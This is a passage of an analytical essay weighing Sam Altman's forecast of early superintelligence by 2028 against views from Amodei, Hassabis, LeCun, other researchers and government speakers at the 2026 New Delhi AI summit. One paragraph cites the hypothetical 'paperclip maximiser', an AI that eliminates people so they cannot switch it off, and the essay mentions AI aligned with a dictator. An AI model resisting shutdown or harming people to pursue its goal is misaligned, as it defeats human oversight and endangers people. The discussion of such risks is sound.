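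At Davos, Amodei did give a date. Two years from January 2026 is January 2028, a month before Altman's "couple of years" would end if read literally. Amodei's claim was also bolder because it covered several fields of science, whereas Altman set no threshold for his "early versions" and gave no year for AI that does better research than the best scientists. Amodei's forecast could therefore fail more easily, but it is still not easy to judge. Hassabis already has a Nobel Prize for his work on AlphaFold, and people could disagree about whether a prize for building an AI system shows that AI does Nobel-level research. Amodei's claim about software developers has a deadline of January 2027, more than a year before Altman's forecast.

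In January, Fortune put OpenAI and Anthropic on one side of the split, as companies whose executives say their models are about to rival human intelligence, and Hassabis on the other. That grouping is more accurate than treating Altman as an outlier. He gave the earliest explicit date in the New Delhi keynotes, but it is wrong to call his view the "most aggressive" among the speakers, because Amodei's was at least as aggressive.

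Amodei's agreement with Altman does little to confirm the forecast. Amodei reasoned from ten years of exponential improvement and Altman from the "current trajectory", so both were extending much the same trend and would both be wrong if it broke. Their agreement does show that the leaders of two top companies held this view, which readers of the news reports could easily have taken for one man's eccentricity. Hassabis had access to comparable internal evidence at Google but gave a later date for what is usually considered an easier milestone, so experience inside a leading laboratory evidently does not settle the question.

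At Davos, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked whether humanity would get through the technology's adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei answered that something might go wrong if everyone raced ahead so fast that there were no guardrails, according to the transcript published by the World Economic Forum. Like Altman when he called for safeguards, Amodei saw a short timeline partly as a reason to take precautions quickly.

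### Slow adoption

Amodei disagreed with some of the more excited talk at the summit about how soon AI's abilities would make a difference. He argued this in a session with Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the Indian technology company Infosys, that the lawyer Rahul Matthan moderated. Voice&Data (2026) reports that Amodei described a "duality" between exponential gains in what models can do and their slow spread through businesses and societies. According to The Core, he thought models were already strong in software engineering and biomedical innovation, but that friction inside organisations was holding back their use.

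He supported this with a thought experiment. If AI stopped improving today, he said, its economic impact could still grow much larger, because adoption takes time. This implies that economic statistics lag behind the technology, since they record what businesses have done with the models they have adopted so far. The discussion drew on India's experience with Aadhaar, its digital identity system, and UPI, its instant payment network, as evidence that a technology's economic effect depends on how it spreads. Amodei credited such infrastructure with helping give people broad access to technology. He also thought AI could speed up catch-up growth in poorer countries, and said that use of Anthropic's models for coding in India had doubled in recent months.

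None of this contradicts Altman's date, and he had told Goenka that society's inertia would slow things down. His data-centre claim is also consistent with a slow pace, because he spoke of intellectual "capacity", which can go unused.

Amodei, who described the friction, had said a month earlier that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. In his keynote he warned that AI might bring a time of disruption "because it is happening so fast". He evidently meant that adoption trails ability by some years, which is slow compared with the monthly improvement in models but still alarmingly quick for workers such as accountants. Anthropic publishes statistics on how AI affects jobs in its Anthropic Economic Index, and Amodei offered to share more of this information with the Indian government. Such data could eventually show how long the lag is.

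Hassabis gave the latest arrival date of the three speakers, but he would rank higher on the size of the effects he expected. He said that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, probably over a decade instead of a century. Together, those figures imply an average pace of change a hundred times that of the Industrial Revolution. He offered them as a loose way of conveying scale, and they are not precise enough to build a model on, but they do describe very rapid change once AGI exists.

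The slow-adoption argument makes Altman's forecast harder to check. If superintelligence can arrive without affecting output or employment for years, flat figures for either in 2028 won't count against him. The evidence will have to come from tests of the systems themselves, and the companies that built the systems control most of those tests. But the frictions Amodei described arise because people in organisations have to learn a new tool and rearrange their work around it. A system that could do a chief executive's job better than any executive ought to be good at rearranging work. If companies had such systems and still struggled for a decade to get any use out of them, that would be a reason to doubt that the systems were as capable as Altman had described.

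## Objections from AI researchers

Soon after Altman's speech, Yann LeCun said at the same summit that superintelligent systems within two years were "just not happening". LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), which he set up after leaving Meta. He thinks the industry is building the wrong kind of system, whereas Amodei and Hassabis differed from Altman mainly over how long very capable AI would take.

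### Whether LeCun was replying to Altman

LeCun appears to have spoken after Altman, although his official slot was noon and Digital Watch lists Altman's as 12:45. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that LeCun spoke "shortly after" Altman. Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), a transcript of LeCun's session, begins with the host thanking Microsoft president Brad Smith for his address, and Digital Watch's *Keynote-Brad Smith* (2026) gives Smith's slot as 1:15, after Altman's.

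The times of the news reports fit that order. ANI's story on the forecast is timestamped 1:28 pm. The live log in Deccan Chronicle's *AI's Global Journey Has Major Role for 'Aspirational India'* (2026) covered Smith at 1:56, and Business Today published its report on LeCun at 2:22. So LeCun almost certainly spoke after Altman, with Smith in between, and the noon slot is probably left over from an earlier programme.

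LeCun's session was not set up as a reply to Altman, whom the moderator, Maria Shakil of India Today, never mentioned. She opened by asking whether humanity was on a path to creating the smartest mind it had ever known, and whether that would happen "in our lifetime". LeCun answered, "Maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine." MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East presented this as his answer to a question about the near term, which makes it sound evasive, but he was giving a very rough date. LeCun was 65, so he probably meant the 2040s or later, though "possibly" left room for an earlier date.

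LeCun made the two-year remark near the end, when Shakil asked whether people were overestimating or underestimating the change. He may have had Altman in mind, or Amodei, who had also spoken of two years at Davos. Either way, he contradicted Altman's forecast, because Altman's "may" implies some chance of success and LeCun treated that chance as negligible.

LeCun was less sure how far away superintelligence was than he was about Altman's date. According to the cleaner of the two transcripts, on Dailymotion, he said "We're still very far from that", immediately corrected himself to "we're getting close", and added that the end of the tunnel was in sight. The headline of French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit* (2026) attributes the words "Superintelligence Isn't Close" to him, but they appear in neither transcript. Neither that article nor the one in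 MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quoted his sentence about two years, the only one that directly addressed Altman's date.

### Retrieval and new mathematics

LeCun called LLMs "incredibly useful" but "mostly information retrieval systems". In his view, they compress what people have already written and make it easy to access, following the printing press, libraries and search engines. If he is right, bigger LLMs will not become superintelligent, because they will still contain only what people already knew.

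He made exceptions for generating code and "maybe" for some kinds of mathematics, where he said the systems seem to do more than retrieve. He added that reasoning in those fields largely means manipulating symbols.

By December the exception for mathematics had become very large. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis had been the most famous open question about prime numbers. In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional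 Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes these as spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously, but never smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder published on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, gives the fullest count. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

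A model can't retrieve a proof that nobody has written. Proofs by people also recombine known techniques and consist mostly of old lemmas, so pointing this out about AI proofs is a weak defence of LeCun's description. In a LessWrong count covering the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against another defence, that AI finds counterexamples by trying a great many candidates, which takes persistence more than insight.

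These results do not refute what LeCun said in New Delhi, because he had exempted mathematics. He did so again in Seoul on 12 October, after the unit distance result but before the other two. Park (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, for the South Korean news site iNews24, that LeCun said there, this time without the "maybe", that apart from mathematics and software development, AI only replays the knowledge humanity has built up.

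LeCun's exception for mathematics and software, however, weakens his objection more than he acknowledged. One of Altman's two examples of superintelligence was AI that does better research than the best scientists, which would include research in mathematics. Software matters even more, because the case for a fast takeoff rests on AI that speeds up AI research, and much of that work is writing and running code. If LLMs go beyond retrieval in these two fields, they may be able to help build their successors, and superintelligence could then arrive sooner than LeCun expects even if he is right that LLMs are not enough.

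His description is more accurate for fields where nobody can check an answer quickly. In mathematics, a model can make a thousand attempts and keep the one that passes. Developers can also train models on such problems automatically, rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones. Neither is possible with a chief executive's decisions, because nobody can quickly check whether they were right. Even with the mathematical results, it is unclear how far the skills that models gain in checkable fields carry over to others.

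### Superintelligence without LLMs

LeCun took a harder line at the Synapse India Conclave, a two-day conference near Delhi that began on 21 February. "We will have superintelligence, no doubt," he said, "but not through LLMs", according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). He had told Shakil that machines would surpass people in every domain "at some point", so his prediction of superintelligence was not a concession to Altman. His criticism of LLMs was blunter than anything he had said at the summit. He argued that LLMs can only predict one word after another, and that even the best of them are less intelligent than a cat. ThePrint's article reports no exception for mathematics or code.

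Predicting the next word fairly describes how developers begin training an LLM and how the finished model produces text, but it leaves out how much the model has to work out to predict well. To predict the last lines of a correct proof it has never seen, for instance, a model has to do something very like finding the proof. When developers later reward a model for right answers, they are no longer teaching it to imitate what people have written.

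LeCun could reply that a system trained in this way is not really an LLM. His claim might then be true, but it would no longer be an objection to the forecast, because Altman did not say what kind of system a superintelligence would be. Altman's phrase "current trajectory" implies that OpenAI expects to build on what it has, but the company could change its methods substantially and still be on that trajectory.

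LeCun has a commercial interest in the failure of LLMs, as Altman has in their success. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, builds world models, and ThePrint, citing Bloomberg, puts its value at $3.5 billion. But he held this opinion before he had a company to promote. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that in February 2025, when he was still chief AI scientist at Meta, which was spending heavily on LLMs, he told AFP that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still describing LLMs as a dead end in July.

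### Robots and the 17-year-old driver

At the summit, LeCun asked why AI can pass the bar exam and win mathematics olympiads when there are still no domestic robots. He said that no car can learn to drive itself with 20 hours of practice, the way a 17-year-old does. His answer was that "we're missing something big still".

This is a version of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that tasks people find difficult are often easy for computers, and vice versa. LeCun explained it by the kind of data involved. Language is a sequence of discrete symbols from a finite set, so a system can give every possible next word a probability. A camera produces a continuous, noisy signal with an enormous number of dimensions, and nobody can list everything that might happen next on a street.

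He said people and animals cope because they have world models. Babies build theirs by watching the world for some months and then interacting with it. The model lets them handle unfamiliar situations, plan a sequence of actions and predict what each will lead to. He said LLMs "don't do this, really."

Some of LeCun's examples were stronger than others. He said "we don't even have self-driving cars", although Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in driverless taxis in several American cities. He later made the more careful claim that a system trained only to imitate millions of hours of human driving is not reliable enough. His point that people can learn to drive in 20 hours is stronger still, because it concerns how fast a system learns, not whether it can eventually do the job. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reversed this point by quoting him as saying that self-driving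 cars "can teach themselves to drive in 20 hours".

An obvious reply is that the teenager has had 17 years of practice at seeing, moving and judging distances, so the 20 hours are only the last stage of a long training. LeCun would agree, since he thinks the world model forms during those years. At Synapse he compared an LLM with a four-year-old child and said the child had taken in as much information as the model, in a richer form. ThePrint gives the amount as "a few trillion TBs", which must be a slip. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and taking in even one trillion terabytes in that time would require about 17 million gigabytes a second. Around a hundred terabytes is more plausible. That is roughly the size of a text of tens of trillions of words, and for the child it means a little under two megabytes a second, much like good-quality video. On that figure the comparison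 makes sense, because the child and the model receive similar amounts of data but only the child learns to pour a glass of water.

Robots improved in 2026, though not quite in the way LeCun was asking for. On 10 November Google DeepMind announced a new model for robots in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This is useful factory work, but production lines are among the most orderly physical settings, and one failure in every 25 attempts would be unacceptable in a self-driving car and annoying in a kitchen robot. LeCun told his Seoul audience in October that robots must be able to do things nobody has trained them to do, and packing parts on a known line is a poor test of that.

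Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ran a test that bears more directly on LeCun's claim about LLMs. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), it gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. A model with no usable grasp of how bodies and objects behave should have scored close to zero. But Astra failed in the other 39, and a simulation leaves out much of the messiness that LeCun says is the real difficulty. Neither company's result shows a machine learning a new physical skill in 20 hours, so neither refutes that part of his argument.

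Altman's two examples, the chief executive and the scientist, mostly work with words, numbers and other people. A system could do both jobs superbly without being able to load a dishwasher. The absence of domestic robots therefore counts against his forecast only if whatever prevents AI from doing housework would also prevent it from doing those jobs.

LeCun does think so, because he holds that planning requires a world model. His argument has some merit, since a chief executive has to predict how customers, rivals and staff will react to a decision, and those reactions, like traffic, are less predictable than algebra. But the proofs of 2026 needed long chains of steps, with earlier steps preparing for later ones, so LLMs can evidently plan when the rules are fixed and known. Evidence against Altman would have to come from their planning in business or laboratory work, where the rules are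 neither fixed nor known, and LeCun offered none.

LeCun and Altman also differed on definitions. LeCun said that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills "extremely quickly", not a collection of skills, and that no set of tests could show whether machines had overtaken people. Altman described superintelligence by the work it would do. If a system ran companies better than anyone alive but took months to learn anything new, it would fit Altman's description, but LeCun could reasonably say that it was less intelligent than people.

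### Seventy years of early predictions

LeCun also said that people had been predicting for 15 years, and really for 60 or 70, that human-level or superhuman AI was a few years off. Each time scientists found a new way of building intelligent machines, he said, somebody announced that a computer would be the smartest entity on the planet within ten years, and such predictions had proved wrong "four or five times". In one well-known case, Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

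A record of five failed ten-year predictions should lower confidence in the next one. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to measure this, estimates the chance of a first success after *n* failures as 1/(*n* + 2). Five failures give one in seven, or about 14%. Altman, however, allowed two years rather than ten. If the chance of success is the same each year, 14% over a decade means only about 3% in the first two years.

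The 3% estimate is a starting point for someone who knows only that the new prediction belongs to the series. The next step is to adjust it for how much better the evidence is this time. Suppose that the AI of 2026 is five times as likely to look the way it does if superintelligence is two years off as it is if superintelligence is further away. The odds then rise fivefold, and 3% becomes about 14%. Anyone who thinks that LLMs are one more impressive method about to hit its limit, as earlier methods did, would use a factor near one and stay at about 3%. The numbers are only illustrative. The record alone makes a two-year forecast unlikely to be right, and the disagreement is over how much the new evidence raises its probability.

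Past failures to predict superintelligence can't refute the forecast, because any invention that arrives late has failed predictions before it. LeCun has no doubt that superintelligence will come, so he has to accept that somebody will eventually predict it correctly after all those failures. A 14% chance, or even 3%, is enough to justify the forecast's "may", but too high to justify LeCun's "just not happening". He needs his argument about the missing world model to support that claim, and he did give "this gap" as his reason.

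LeCun also objected to the idea that human-level AI will be "an event". He told Shakil that there is no single secret to discover and that progress will be continuous. Altman's "early versions" and "development curve" also describe something gradual, so this objection applies better to other people than to him. The two men do disagree about the economy. LeCun rejected any "identifiable point" at which it takes off, and cited economists who have studied earlier technological revolutions, including Philippe Aghion and Erik Brynjolfsson. He said that they expect AI to raise productivity by about 0.6% a year, which would come to some 6% over a decade. He called that "quite big". But an estimate based on earlier technologies is only as good as the assumption that AI will behave like them, which Altman disputes.

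In the meantime, LeCun expects AI to be "an amplifier for human intelligence". He said everyone will manage a staff of intelligent machines, some of them smarter than their manager, as a good professor's students are. Smith had made a similar argument just before him. He said human capability is "neither fixed nor finite", and that everyone in the hall was already a genius compared with the people of the Bronze Age. Neither man mentioned the data-centre claim, but both gave a reason to doubt that anyone could check it. If a chemist and an AI model design a drug together and neither could have done it alone, there is no good way to measure how much of the work was done inside a data centre.

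### Abilities that Hassabis found missing

On 18 February, the day before Altman spoke, Hassabis named three things that current AI systems lack (Mathrubhumi, 2026). He said they do not learn continually, but are "kind of frozen" once they have been trained and released. They can plan over short periods but not long ones. They are also inconsistent, winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad while sometimes getting elementary mathematics wrong. He said a true general intelligence would not have "that kind of jaggedness".

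He was explaining why AI was not yet AGI, which he thought was about five years away or a little more. He did not say that LLMs were a dead end. Engineers might close or work around each gap he listed, so his objection is easier to overcome and to test than LeCun's.

Continual learning matters a great deal for one of Altman's examples, the chief executive. An executive who forgot each week everything she had learned since being hired would not keep the job for long. Models can partly compensate by keeping notes and rereading them, and their developers can retrain them every few months. Whether that is enough probably depends on the job. A mathematician can do a lot with a fixed education and good notes, but much of what an executive knows is about particular people, and it goes out of date.

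The gap in planning narrowed during 2026, if OpenAI's measurements of its research "intern" are right. But the company described only a few days' work. Research programmes last much longer, and a chief executive may have to commit money to a factory that will open in four years.

The mathematical results are weak evidence of consistency because a list of solved problems leaves out the failed attempts. Proof checkers also reject bad proofs, so a brilliant but unreliable system is much more useful in mathematics than in a hospital or a boardroom, where someone may act on a mistake before anybody notices it. If AI abilities remain this uneven, the early versions of superintelligence that Altman predicted will probably be able to do research before they can replace chief executives like him.

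### Opinion among other researchers

Many academics shared LeCun's view of scaling a year before the summit. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI researchers, more than three-quarters of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI, Barfield reported in March 2025. Altman's earlier remark that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view" had prompted the article.

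The survey is weak evidence about Altman's 2026 forecast. Its question was about AGI, not superintelligence, and gave no date. A respondent could expect scaling alone to fail but a new idea to succeed by 2028, and companies were already combining larger models with new kinds of training. "Current approaches" also referred to those of early 2025, before nearly all the mathematical results that have since changed the debate.

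Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that the gap in opinion between academics and companies may reflect how people choose their careers. Researchers who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join a company that is investing heavily in them. The same sorting would leave the doubters in the universities. Each side's opinions would then depend partly on who joined it, so a majority on either side would prove little about which is right.

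Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, which promotes open-source technology, followed LeCun in the Dailymotion video. Brock is not an AI researcher, but Shakil asked her the same opening question. She said the products she saw coming to market were "nowhere near" the smartest mind ever known, but added that nobody could know what would happen tomorrow. That qualification is fair, because Altman was judging partly by models that OpenAI had not released.

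Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for work on deep learning, are much more worried than he is about the dangers of powerful AI, though that doesn't mean either of them accepts Altman's date. LeCun dismissed the danger at Synapse. He said that people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines will have this desire only if someone builds it in. "Of course, we won't do that," he added.

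Even if he is right about the machines' desires, his argument does not answer the usual worry, which Barfield illustrates with the "paperclip maximiser". This imaginary AI has no wish to rule anyone, but gets rid of people because they might switch it off before it has made enough paperclips. His argument also leaves out the danger that Altman stressed most in his speech, that a company or government could use AI to dominate everyone else, which requires only a desire that human beings already have.

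Ó hÉigeartaigh thought in 2025 that Altman and Amodei might well be too optimistic about when super-AI would arrive, but that people should take the prospect seriously anyway. If there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, he said, "we'd put some time into planning for it". He expected politicians to be hard to persuade, because talk of super-AI sets off an "immune reaction" in people who think it sounds like science fiction. In Seoul, LeCun dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as "science fiction".

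## Responses from governments and policy commentators

The most prominent officials at the summit neither endorsed nor disputed Altman's forecast. The summit's joint statement, the New Delhi Declaration, does not contain the terms "superintelligence" or "AGI", and neither do the main speeches of Narendra Modi, French president Emmanuel Macron, António Guterres and Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation. None of the four gave a date for any level of AI ability.

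Guterres, Macron and Modi had finished speaking before Altman began at 12:45. Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026) lists Macron at 10:15, straight after Guterres, and Business Today's report on Modi's speech, *PM Modi presents MANAV Vision at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), is marked as updated at 11:38. They could still have raised the subject, because Altman had made nearly the same forecast in September and Amodei had given a similar date at Davos in January. Timing is a weaker explanation for Kratsios's silence, since he spoke the next day, Friday 20 February. Guterres gave a second speech that Friday, and UN News' report on it, *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026), doesn't mention superintelligence either.

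### The Declaration and the speeches

*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists eighty-seven countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsers. The countries include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. The text comes closest to the forecast in its preamble, which describes AI as "an inflection point in the trajectory of technological evolution". The rest covers access to AI, skills, energy use, science and economic growth. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk".

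The only danger the text mentions is "potential security aspects", so the drafters would probably have left superintelligence out whatever they thought of the date Altman forecast.

Diplomats were also circulating a draft declaration well before Altman spoke. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, is a revised version with the same opening sentence as the final text. Leaders settled the text in their sessions of 18 and 19 February, according to The Hans India's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted*, so they had an afternoon at most to add anything in response to Altman. By Friday, India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was telling reporters that there was "huge consensus" and that he was only trying to raise the number of signatories. Common Dreams' *US opposes AI rules*, which quotes him, predicted that the United States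 would not sign. It did sign, which was easy because the Declaration imposes no obligations.

Modi came closest to explaining why a head of government might set such forecasts aside. In PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he ranked AI with fire, writing and wireless communication and called its speed and scale unprecedented. But he thought the real question was "what we choose to do with it today", not what AI might do in future. He compared AI to GPS, which suggests a route and leaves the decision to the driver. The comparison suits today's chatbots but is harder to apply to a system that runs a company better than its chief executive, because people who got worse results whenever they overruled such a system would soon stop overruling it.

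Modi and Macron called for safety, as Kapoor (2026) reported in the headline of *India AI summit*, for the German broadcaster DW. But Modi was talking mainly about labelling AI-generated content and protecting children, and Macron about keeping under-15s off social networks.

Macron saw "a huge acceleration" under way, but his main concern was independence from American and Chinese companies. He praised LeCun's AMI Labs and India's choice of small models that run on a phone, and he disputed the idea that a country needs $400 billion to be in the race. French policy is thus partly a bet that the best-funded laboratories will not pull far ahead. If the largest data centres produce early superintelligence in 2028, France will have lost that bet, so Macron has a reason to plan for the forecast even if he doubts it.

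Altman had raised several questions that only governments could address. He said nobody yet knows how to think about a superintelligence aligned with a dictator, countries using AI to fight new kinds of war, or whether societies will need new social contracts. He wanted a debate "before we're all surprised", according to Digital Watch. Kratsios did not address these questions when he spoke the next day.

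Speeches are a poor guide to what ministries are planning. A government with a contingency plan for superintelligence would have little reason to announce it in New Delhi. The silence shows that officials did not think the forecast needed a public answer, but it does not show that they disbelieved it.

### The proposed international body

Kratsios (2026) indirectly answered Altman's suggestion of something like the IAEA in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". He criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance by name, accusing it of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". He also objected to policy that focuses on "speculative risks". These would presumably include superintelligence in 2028, but he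 did not say so, and the "obsessions" he named were climate and equity.

Altman and Kratsios both warned of tyranny. Altman feared that one company or country would control the most powerful AI, while Kratsios feared that officials would use safety as a pretext for controlling it. An international inspectorate would reduce the danger Altman described, but it could create the one Kratsios described if its members ran it badly. The IAEA is some evidence against Kratsios's view, since it inspects nuclear plants without owning them and its member states have kept their own nuclear industries. But Kratsios said that the world had abandoned nuclear power for decades, and with it "a foundation for a future of abundance", and he did not want fear to hold back AI in the same way.

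The American programme he presented was mainly about getting people to use AI. He called adoption "the critical bottleneck" and announced finance for developing countries that import American AI and a new branch of the Peace Corps to help them install it. The programme also included an initiative on secure standards for AI agents, which would be more relevant to a superintelligence, but he wanted industry to lead it and gave public confidence as one of its purposes.

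The UN responded with a scientific panel. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, Guterres announced the appointment of its 40 members and said the world must replace "hype and fear" with "shared evidence". On Friday he added that policy "cannot be built on guesswork". AFP's report that day, published in SpaceDaily as *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), covered the panel alongside Kratsios's rejection and compared the panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

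If the comparison with the IPCC is right, the panel is far from what Altman asked for, because the IPCC reviews published research and has no inspectors. Much of the best evidence on how close superintelligence is is in companies' unreleased models, and a panel with no right to examine them has to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

Altman also wanted a body that could respond rapidly. The IPCC took about two years to produce its first report. The AI panel first met soon after the summit, as Guterres told its members in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. It has already issued a preliminary report, which he presented to the press in *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) at the launch of the preliminary report*. Such a panel could most help a finance minister who had listened to Altman by estimating how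 likely he was to be right.

### Commentary on the summit

In a 23 February commentary on the forecast for the Australian Financial Review, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Warns the World Is Unprepared for Superintelligence*, Wroe (2026) asked whether any of the leaders or policymakers in the room had wondered, "What if he's right?" The line under the headline called the summit "one more alarm bell" that governments don't know how to respond to predictions from people at the frontier. David Wroe is a senior fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and used to report on defence, where people routinely plan for events they consider unlikely. We can't know what the leaders asked themselves, but the public record of the week supports him to the extent that they said little about the forecast. Like several reporters, he left out the words "early versions", which made the forecast sound bolder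 than it was.

Two critics at Tech Policy Press, an American site on technology and democracy, wrote about the summit before Altman spoke. Their articles were not about his forecast, but they help to explain why it drew so little official response. In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, Apar Gupta (2026), who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, drew on an analysis of the summit's 793 public events. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%. Chief executives had a roundtable and a plenary, while labour leaders and human rights defenders had no comparable platform. Gupta argued that this gave companies parity with sovereign governments and let them negotiate the rules for AI directly with states.

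*India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (Sinha, 2026) described the Paris and New Delhi summits as "trade events" meant mainly to attract investment. Amber Sinha had hoped that India would bring middle powers together to contest the concentration of AI in a few hands. Altman said he feared this concentration too, but Sinha was partly criticizing companies like his.

Events on the day of the speech support them. At the afternoon's Leaders' Plenary, Sundar Pichai promoted Google's $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary*. A host seeking that much investment is unlikely to question its guests closely about superintelligence. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, pointed out that organisers had kept civil society groups out of the main discussions. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*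 notes that she said this on a panel "in a far-off room", in the last session of the last day.

Gupta also doubted that any declaration would matter. He cited a framework for digital public infrastructure that India had promoted at the G20, which included commitments to transparency. India then brought in a data protection law that, according to transparency campaigners, weakened the public's right to information. On that precedent, a sentence about superintelligence in the New Delhi declaration might have changed nothing.

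The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave a much more favorable account of the summit. Its article, *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, welcomed the move from the "unrealistic science-fiction worries" of 2023 to practical matters such as access to computing power. It gave no reasons for calling those worries unrealistic. It listed Altman among the star guests but left out his forecast of when superintelligence could arrive.

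### Preparing now or dealing with present harms

Preparing now can make sense even if the chance of early superintelligence by 2028 is only 3%, roughly the estimate based on the record of failed predictions alone. Governments stockpile vaccines and rehearse for pandemics that are about as unlikely in any one year, because a severe pandemic does enormous harm and vaccine factories take too long to build once one has started.

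International institutions take even longer to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was established in July 1957. If governments had started on an AI equivalent the day Altman spoke and moved at the same pace, they would finish in autumn 2029, after both of the dates he gave. At that pace, governments that wait for conclusive evidence will not have such a body in time.

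A worldwide halt to AI development would be hard to justify on a 3% probability, and Kratsios's point about nuclear power is a strong argument against restrictions of that kind. It is a much weaker argument against steps that impose little burden, such as giving inspectors access to unreleased models or agreeing in advance which test results should count as a warning. Those steps would be worthwhile even if superintelligence took until 2045.

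The best argument for considering all this a distraction is that many governments have little influence over superintelligence, even if it is possible. Most of the countries that signed the Declaration have no laboratory that could build one and no say over the American companies that might. An official there who spends a month on Altman's forecast will probably not affect what happens in 2028, but could use that month to fix a welfare system that is already hurting people. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) describes an automated system in the Indian state of Telangana that excludes thousands of people from help with food, income and housing.

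Before the summit, AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* criticised formal commitments on AI for covering "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and offering much less on labour, competition or children's safety online. Kratsios also thought that a focus on speculative risks held developing countries back, but he wanted fewer rules, while Amnesty wanted binding prohibitions.

Countries also have needs that a forecast about the most advanced systems does not address. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that many panellists in New Delhi favoured building on national needs and strengths over competing to develop the largest models. They often mentioned extending AI to more languages. Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told Jett and Perlo that it was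 good for the world not to see AI only as a race between the United States and China. Talk of superintelligence tends to revive that view, since few other countries could hope to win such a race.

The New Delhi summit was a rough test of whether talk of superintelligence crowds out attention to present harms, and the result does not favour the critics who say it does. The leading officials left superintelligence out of their speeches, yet Amnesty still called for binding guardrails afterwards. Investment had more to do with the lack of such guardrails than talk of superintelligence did. The Bletchley Park summit, where existential risk was the main subject, had arguably done better. *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, a Deccan Herald opinion article about biometric surveillance and algorithmic management, calls Bletchley the closest governments have come to concrete commitments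 that bind technology companies. Two summits can't settle the question, particularly as the American government changed between them.

The point about what each government can do is still a good one, but it applies to some governments more than others. Senegal or Bolivia may well be right to put languages, schools and welfare systems first. The United States can't claim that it has no influence over OpenAI, and its delegation was the one that rejected global governance outright.

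## The argument that the forecast served OpenAI's finances

The incentive argument holds that OpenAI's need to raise money, and to justify raising it, explains the forecast or is a reason to discount it. OpenAI was then finishing the first phase of the largest funding round in its history, and investors will presumably pay more for a company two years from superintelligence than for one with a popular chatbot. If the forecast was a sales pitch, governments would have had a good excuse for ignoring it.

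### OpenAI's finances in February 2026

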